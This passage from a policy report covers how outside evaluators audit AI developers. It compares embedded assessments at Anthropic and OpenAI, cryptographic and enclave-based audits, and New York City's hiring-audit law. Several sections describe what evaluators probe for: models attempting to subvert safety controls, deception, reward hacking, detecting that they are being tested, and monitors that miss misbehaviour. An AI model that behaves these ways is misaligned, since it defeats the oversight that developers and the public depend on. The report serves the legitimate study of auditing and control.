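| Second | None | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

These tiers describe what evaluators may see and publish, so they are not assurance levels like those of Brundage and colleagues.

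Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

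For METR, these terms come close to what Amodei promised. They are better than the terms METR had arranged earlier for the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. How much better depends on the predefined categories. If one covers methods that speed up research, Anthropic could still remove most of the evidence it removed in November.

SecureBio's terms do not meet the pledge, because an evaluator that needs approval to publish is under editorial control. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a working relationship. That condition may be reasonable for a first review, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report.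 Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company.

The terms for Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, were less clear. Anthropic had named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

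### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, and the agreements differ so much that a reader learns very little from the phrase "embedded assessor".

**Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, has the most detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' safety controls:

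1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo needs to work inside the company to assess the third claim. Tests can show what a model does when someone tries to provoke it, but only OpenAI's internal records can show what its models did while its staff were using them. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. However, Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property.

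**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful actions.) METR can set its own priorities, query the relevant checkpoints, and read the run's training transcripts and monitoring records. But OpenAI and METR limited this first phase to a single run, so METR cannot learn from it whether other runs went worse. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

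Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The review assesses OpenAI's tests, so even a favourable result would not establish that the models are safe.

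Goodfire, a company that makes tools for interpreting models' internals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outside company that helps fix a product is poorly placed to judge it for the public.

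### Talking to OpenAI's staff

The sharpest disagreement was over conversations with employees. OpenAI drew up a list of staff whom Apollo may interview. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

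Apollo also has difficulty publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo may publish that only if it can verify the fact independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from misunderstandings such as the confusion over "PHASEONE". But it works badly for anyone who wants to report a problem discreetly. An engineer who is not on the list would have to tell OpenAI before explaining the problem to Apollo, and one who is on it might expect OpenAI to guess the source of a request for attestation.

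These conditions fall well short of "employee-like access", since an employee can usually ask a colleague in another team a question without clearing it first. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors. He also notes that OpenAI tied the announcement to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of September, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors examine.

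OpenAI came closer to giving evaluators the editorial independence it promised. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. This should stop OpenAI from openly deleting criticism, but a company could still classify the most embarrassing evidence as confidential. How well the rule protects evaluators' independence therefore depends a lot on what they can say about a redaction.

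### What evaluators can say about a redaction

Evaluators gained more freedom in this respect during 2026.

| Assessment | People and time | What the company could redact | What evaluators could say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring (July to August) | Two researchers, three weeks | Sensitive information in a short public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face (July to August) | Three researchers, six days on site | Anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Whether important information was missing that they could not describe |
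| Acceleration at Anthropic (August to October) | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Anything non-public | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's third-tier access at Anthropic (from October) | Six people | Only narrow, predefined categories | Also whether the redactions were justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced in November) | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

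An evaluator's right to describe redactions exposes the company to more public scrutiny for withholding evidence, even though readers still cannot see that evidence. For example, without METR's statement about the acceleration assessment, readers would have seen an estimate with a confidence interval and some supporting data, and would probably have assumed that these were the main grounds for the conclusion. Instead, news outlets reported the redactions along with the estimate, and an Anthropic co-founder had to defend the redactions in public.

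The last two rows of the table describe terms rather than results, since neither team had published a report under those terms by the end of November. McCandlish described METR's acceleration study as separate from the embedded evaluations Anthropic promised in September, so the study does not show how the new terms work in practice.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Money is the simplest threat to independence, and METR, which is funded by donations, has dealt with it better than most. But it still relies on free use of the companies' models. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits from OpenAI in their investigation, which they needed to analyse so many transcripts. The credits are not income that METR could spend on salaries. But an outside group that had to pay for the same analysis might not have been able to afford it, so how thorough the investigation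 could be depended on OpenAI's generosity.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, since a company that only wanted money would probably have sold. Still, a possible buyer is not an ordinary client, so readers of Goodfire's publications should know about OpenAI's reported interest.

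A company can also influence the outcome by choosing the evaluator, even if it never interferes afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both pick their own evaluators and, unless a law requires an audit, can decide not to have one. The organisations they picked in 2026 are credible, and several have published unwelcome findings. But readers can't see which evaluators the companies rejected, or which declined because they found the terms unacceptable.

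Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for future access is probably the hardest problem to solve. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, but any evaluator that needs Anthropic's permission to test unreleased models is surely operationally dependent on it. NPR describes the relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic".

Wijk and colleagues wrote with unusual frankness that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns influenced their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They stand by their claims and conclusions, but a team that had no reason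 to worry about being invited back might have emphasised different things.

The evidence from 2026 does not suggest that evaluators simply approve whatever a company does. Alongside its acceleration study, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). METR also published its finding that Anthropic was speeding up while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Both findings were inconvenient for a company about to sell shares. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny that autumn, and ending an evaluator's access after a critical report would have looked very bad. Evaluators may have less protection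 once the public loses interest.

Even a fully independent team can only examine what it has time for. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has some interest in saying that more testing is needed, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point, because three skilled people with unusually good access to a single incident could not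 read all the evidence.

Investigators who use AI agents to read transcripts, as those three did, depend on the audited company in another way if the agents run on its models, because they are relying on the product they are supposed to assess. A team can reduce this risk by having people reread a random sample of the transcripts, or by running the same analysis with another developer's model if the company allows its transcripts to be shared externally. More staff would help too, but a team of six that chooses what to investigate may learn more about a company's weaknesses than a team of sixty limited to files the company has selected.

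## Technical ways to share access and protect secrets

An auditor can study a model without receiving a copy. The company can run the auditor's experiments on its own computers, both sides can load their secrets into hardware that neither can look inside, or the company can prove mathematically that it computed a result correctly. The hardware and mathematical methods give stronger guarantees than a company's word, but researchers have mostly demonstrated them on models far smaller than those auditors worry about most.

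### Research interfaces

With structured access, a developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders carry out chosen operations through a controlled interface. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve researchers to find out which operations researchers need. They recommended that developers build "research APIs" that offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about the model, and related models of different sizes. They also recommended keeping old versions available so that others can repeat an experiment after a new release.

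Bucknall and Trager left reading and changing activations out of this recommendation, although the people who study models' internals needed this access most. They considered the methods immature and the information too sensitive, because someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately work out the weights. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get y = Wx, so each pair of x and y that an auditor sees provides some equations about W. If x contains 4,096 numbers, 4,096 sufficiently different pairs are enough to solve for the whole table. A model produces about that many pairs when it reads 3,000 words of text.

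A developer can make this much harder by showing activations at only a few points in the model, or by running the auditor's probe itself and returning only the result. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how well this would work. One thought outsiders could map some of a model's structure without seeing the numbers, while another expected any useful interface to reveal details of the architecture, such as the number and size of its layers.

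The tools have improved a lot since then. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working interface for open models. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary code, and the NNsight software turns it into a list of operations and sends it to a shared server. The server carries out these operations while it runs the model, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, setting three of a model's internal values to 10 while it continues the phrase "The truth is the" changes its answer from "truth" to "lie". The same code works on a model with 405 billion parameters, which few universities could run themselves. On its own page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the National Deep Inference Fabric also offers to load other open models on demand.

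This solves most of the engineering problems but not the security ones. NNsight lets researchers run almost any experiment they could run on a local copy, and even save the weights, which does no harm if the weights are already public. The developer of a closed model would have to decide which values may leave the server, and each restriction would rule out some experiments. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complain that the American AI industry blocks the access that such research requires. Bau helped build NNsight, so he has an interest in the matter, but evaluators' experience with closed models supports the complaint.

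### An interface or a desk in the office

Evaluators who work on company premises, as METR's did in 2026, can follow up anything odd they notice, whereas an interface permits only the operations its designers thought of. But many auditors can use an interface at once, they can repeat the same test after every update, and a second team can check the first team's result by running the same experiment. An interface also avoids the risk of evaluators remembering what they saw at one company when they go to work at the next.

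The security risks differ too. Someone who steals an auditor's password may be able to use a remote interface from anywhere, but would have more trouble using a computer that never leaves the building. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the audit, make every other kind of risk worse. They recommend credentials that expire automatically, logs of every session, and work environments that block file exports. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. A company could contain much of this risk by giving auditors a separate copy of the model that never serves customers.

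Bucknall and Trager mention another arrangement, proposed by the nonprofit OpenMined. The auditor writes and debugs the test code on a mock system with invented data, and the company then runs the code on the real system. The company can read the code first to check that it does nothing harmful, and the auditor never accesses the real data.

With all of these arrangements, however, the company can see the auditor's questions and could train its next model on them. The auditor also has to trust the company to run the right model and report the result honestly.

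### An audit in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that runs code in isolation and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read the data or change the program. The hardware also contains a secret key, with which it signs a statement of what software is running. This statement is an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to protect the developer and the auditor from each other. An audit works as follows:

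1. The auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator. The developer doesn't see them.
2. The enclave starts from published software, which anyone can inspect and rebuild. It creates a new encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement that this software created this key.
3. The developer and the auditor both check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model's weights so that only this enclave can read them, and loads them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
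4. The enclave calculates a hash of everything it has received. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file and doesn't reveal what the file contains.
5. The enclave runs the test. The test code produces one overall result, such as the percentage of harmful replies.
6. The hardware signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.

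Outsiders learn the result and the hashes, while the weights, the questions and the individual replies stay inside. The developer therefore can't train on the questions, and the auditor can't copy the model. But the auditor can't read the replies either. If an automatic grader misgrades half of them, nobody will notice, and an auditor who gets a surprising score can't investigate it. The developer also has to let code it can't inspect run on its weights. It can limit the risk that the code leaks them by requiring a short result, such as a single percentage, which is too small to contain the weights.

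The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in an Amazon enclave. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three public test sets, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They compared the enclave with the same processor cores without an enclave, and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models.

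| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on the general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Most of the rest of the overhead arose because this kind of enclave can't use a GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues give the overall cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the column without an enclave. By their own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.)

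These multiples are manageable for an audit. A test of 3,000 questions with 300-token replies would cost about $52 and take 5.7 days in one enclave, compared with $1 and 75 minutes on the GPU. An auditor could split the work between several enclaves to save time, and $52 is far less than the price of a professional audit. The size of the model is a more serious obstacle. A frontier model needs many GPUs, and according to Schnabl and colleagues, the GPU enclaves available in 2025 could not span more than one GPU. They expected a single-GPU version to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

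Everyone involved also has to trust the company that made the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for example by inferring secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. The parties could run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. To fool a sceptical reader, a forger would then have to break the enclave that reader trusts. But this would make a leak more likely, because a single broken enclave would be enough to expose the weights.

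### An audit by mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The proof requires no special hardware, and the company can't cheat unless it breaks the underlying cryptography. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed an audit of this kind:

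1. The company publishes a hash of each training example. This commits it to the data, because any later change would alter the hash.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the company uses the examples, so that it can't choose an order that suits it.
3. The company trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of examples, it produces a proof that it calculated the new weights correctly from the old weights and the committed data.
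4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends a program that asks a question, such as whether any training image closely resembles a certain photographer's work.
6. The company runs the program on the committed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a proof. Anyone can check the proof without contacting the company.

To produce a proof, software turns the whole calculation into equations between whole numbers, and then into polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point almost certainly exposes a false calculation. Even simple steps need care. Suppose the company has to prove that it divided a by c and rounded down to b. It can show that a = b × c + r, where the remainder r is at least 0 and less than c. But training consists of many tiny adjustments, and rounding them all down distorts the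 result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore round to the nearest whole number with the equation

2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For 7 divided by 4, this gives 18 = 8 × 2 + 2, so the answer is 2, whereas rounding down would have given 1. The change improved accuracy on image models by up to 11.3 percentage points.

The researchers tested their method on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, and on a small film recommender. For the classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, and doubling the precision of the numbers roughly doubled the time. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. At the highest precision, proving one pass through 15,557 skin images would take one machine about two months, though a company could divide the work among many machines.

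Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the costs from the price of cloud computing:

- It would cost $0.42 to check whether the film system ranks an item lower than it should, with an error of at most 5 percentage points, or $10.59 for an error of at most 1 point.
- A search of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images would cost $108.
- Proving the training of an image classifier would cost $282 or more, if the company accepts a loss of up to one percentage point of accuracy.
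- Testing how the film system would behave after a change to its training would cost $8,456, because the company has to train it twice.

The paper compares the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison favors the method, because a financial audit covers a whole corporation and the $8,456 covers one experiment on one small model. A fairer comparison is with other ways of keeping the data secret, such as multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. The researchers estimate that training an eight-layer image model this way, with protection against cheating, could require $450,000 in data transfer fees alone.

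### How large a model can be

Proving that a model gave a certain answer is much easier than proving how a company trained it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing method, zkLLM, on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. At that speed, one machine would need about two weeks to produce proofs for an audit with 3,000 questions. The paper also proposes a method that takes only milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights and cover only the values along a path through the network.

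*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework "capable of supporting" DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs whose size and checking time don't grow with the model. Neither property determines how long the developer needs to produce a proof, the step that takes the most computation. Five months later, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called producing proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that many machines can work at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

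For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers timed individual operations on artificial data and added up the times, rather than proving a complete training run. Sharing a machine with other users could make the process up to 70 times slower. Because real training repeats these operations very many times, it is unrealistic for now to demand a proof covering a frontier model's entire training.

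Cryptographic proofs are much better suited to small models that make decisions about people. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a company can prove that it trained a decision tree under a fairness constraint without revealing the tree or the data. A lender could similarly prove that it used one committed rule for all its decisions and that nationality was not an input. The lender would then find it much harder to invent a different excuse for each applicant, but it could still discriminate indirectly.

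### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof certifies that a model gave harmful replies to 2.4 percent of 500 prompts. Readers can be sure that the developer did not invent the number or drop the worst replies. They still have to check whether the prompts resembled real use, whether the grader identified harm correctly, and whether the model detected that it was being tested. A certificate may even make people trust a weak test more.

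How sure an auditor can be that the data is complete depends on what the company proved. If the company only commits to a dataset and proves that it contains no copyrighted books, it may have trained the model on other data. A proof of training rules this out by showing that the weights follow from the committed data. But if training started from a public model, the books may have been in that model's training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against poisoned data, which someone has manipulated to make the model misbehave. In an audit of a hiring tool, the company could delete the most embarrassing cases before committing to the records, and every calculation on the remaining records would still be correct.

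The certificate also applies only to the model whose hash it contains. A developer could load a cautious model into the enclave, publish its excellent score, and serve customers a different model. Statistical tests of an API might expose this, but they can miss small or partial substitutions.

### Linking the audited model to users

To close this last gap, the developer has to provide evidence with its replies to users as well as with the audit. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer also serves the model from an enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the public log and does not start if they differ. The user sends an encrypted question and receives a reply with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the reply and the audit result. A user who later finds a serious fault in the reply can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited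 model produced the reply.

This helps only if someone checks the statements and rejects replies that come without one. The pharmacy could do these checks for the model it rents. Its customers would need their own software to do them, because the pharmacy's website could alter a reply after it leaves the enclave. The developer would also have to run all its traffic in enclaves, which costs far more than a single audit.

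Under the prototype's design, a developer may audit a compressed model and serve the full one, as long as an enclave certifies that the compressed model was made from the full one. This certificate does not prove that the two behave alike. In the researchers' tests, the two models' general knowledge scores differed by more than seven points, so auditing the version that customers will use is safer.

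The developer could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every reply, but six minutes is too long for a customer to wait for an answer. Spot checks would be more practical. The pharmacy could keep its replies, pick 300 at random each month, and ask the developer to prove that the audited model wrote them. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of replies, the pharmacy would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99^300). At the speed measured for the 7-billion-parameter model, one machine would need about 32 hours to produce the 300 proofs. The developer would have to commit in advance to the random numbers behind each reply, so that it couldn't pick convenient ones afterwards.

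Even then, the evidence covers only the model, not the whole deployed system. The parties could extend it by having the enclave also measure the system prompt, the filters and the list of tools. Any change to these would then alter the hash, and the public log would show that the audited configuration was no longer in use, even if nobody repeated the audit. But ordinary improvements would alter the hash too, so developers and auditors would need rules about which changes require a new test.

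| Method | Secret protected | Question answered | Cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Weights, if the company limits what leaves the server | How does the model respond to permitted experiments? | Computing time and security staff | Works for open models with up to 405 billion parameters |
| Supervised work on premises | Files and weights, but not what evaluators remember | What do the model, the records and the staff reveal together? | Staff time on both sides | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
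| Enclave | Weights and test questions | What did this model score on this test? | About 48 times the price of a GPU in the 2025 prototype | Prototype with 8 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Weights | Did this model give this answer? | 388 seconds per proof with 7 billion parameters | Research, with claims of support for 671 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Training data and weights, but not the architecture | Did this data produce this model? | An estimated $282 or more for a small image classifier | Small models, with partial measurements for up to 13 billion |

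*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where people want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware. For language models, enclaves seem the better investment at present, because their main limitation is the supply of suitable chips, whereas zero-knowledge proofs need far more computation than the model itself. Neither can replace people asking questions on the premises, who are much better placed to discover that the test misses an important risk or that someone removed records before the audit. Once they have designed a good test, an enclave could repeat it after every update without another visit.

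## Legal rights of access and research without company consent

A law can require a company to be audited without giving the auditor a right to see anything. Suppose a city required the pharmacy chain to have its assistant audited every year. The chain could comply by hiring an auditor and handing over 50 transcripts of its own choosing. To prevent this, the law would also have to state what the auditor can demand and what happens if the company refuses. New York City's law, the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, gives auditors no right of access.

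### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess employees for promotion in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

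The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so if a tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a ratio below 0.8 might draw scrutiny under federal discrimination law because of the four-fifths rule.

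According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors, or whoever sets their standards, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and the city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors elsewhere. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems, which they would need to audit the algorithm. An auditor can refuse to sign a report without better evidence, but the employer can then look for a less demanding auditor.

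### What a missing report means

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. Wright and colleagues checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any errors.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
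|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95 percent of employers for which the study found no published report did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website, or have an audit that it doesn't want to publish. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

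Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that they are exempt. Two employers could use the same tool, and only the one that gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which might count as a success for the law.

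The study has limits. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not submit applications and would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The law was also only a few months old at the time.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated that rule. Several auditors had clients who had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues don't know why, and the employer didn't reply to them.

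Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the audits find a ratio below 0.8. If every employer with a good result publishes it and only one with a bad result does, readers will see 51 reports, 50 of them good. The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad results. The city can fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law would cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score, and collect all reports in one public place.

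### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

If people left the questions about race and sex blank, the city doesn't allow auditors to fill the gaps in an employer's historical records by inferring the answers, for example from names. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that these people therefore drop out of the impact ratio calculation. The published report has to state how many there are, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025).

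Readers can tell from that number that there is a problem, but not how large it is. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 200 of each don't state their sex. The tool shortlists 30 percent of the men in both groups and 30 percent of the women who answered, but only 10 percent of the women who didn't. The auditor reports an impact ratio of 1.0 with 400 people unknown. The true ratio is 0.73, because the tool shortlisted 150 men and only 110 women, but readers couldn't learn this from the report. If the blanks were spread evenly among all kinds of applicants, they would distort the ratio much less, but an auditor usually can't check whether they are.

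An employer without enough historical data can have the tool audited on test data, meaning data that doesn't come from the tool's use in real hiring decisions. Test data can have fewer gaps, but it may not resemble the employer's applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements, demographic coverage and data reliability among the law's main difficulties. They work for Eticas, which has built software for these audits.

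The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because estimates for small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted a fifth of all impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups. A percentage is the wrong threshold, because the margin of error depends on the number of people in the group and hardly at all on their share of the total. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, auditors could leave out a group of 1,900, even though they could estimate a selection rate of about 30 percent for that group to within about 2 percentage points. A group of 11 in an audit of 500 is above the threshold, but the estimate would be almost worthless. A minimum group size would have excluded unreliable figures but kept the groups that auditors could measure.

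### An audit of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

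A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Even with a working hotline, rejected applicants would not have been able to tell whether a tool was involved or how much weight the employer gave it.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and method, and how the company had published the results. These are not court findings, and one company may account for several. But the difference is large, and DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own investigation procedure nor consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers known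 to have published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that the department overlooked faults in published reports, but it does not cover employers who published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It plans to ask the technology office for help, interview people, watch demonstrations of hiring tools and read their documentation. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so it will probably continue to see no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

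Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thinks it does. The Comptroller's view probably deserves more weight because it drew on interviews with the city's officials. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells help with these audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on them, so both firms have some interest in predicting stricter enforcement.

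### What other laws let auditors see

Newer laws and bills describe the auditor's access in more detail. The table compares New York City's law with two European laws and an American bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require two separate audits.

| Law | Who faces the audit | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers that use covered hiring tools | Not specified | The public gets a summary | None for refusing the auditor. Employers without an audit risk $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
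| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | All relevant data and premises, with answers to questions | Regulators get the full report, and the public a version that may have redactions | Up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
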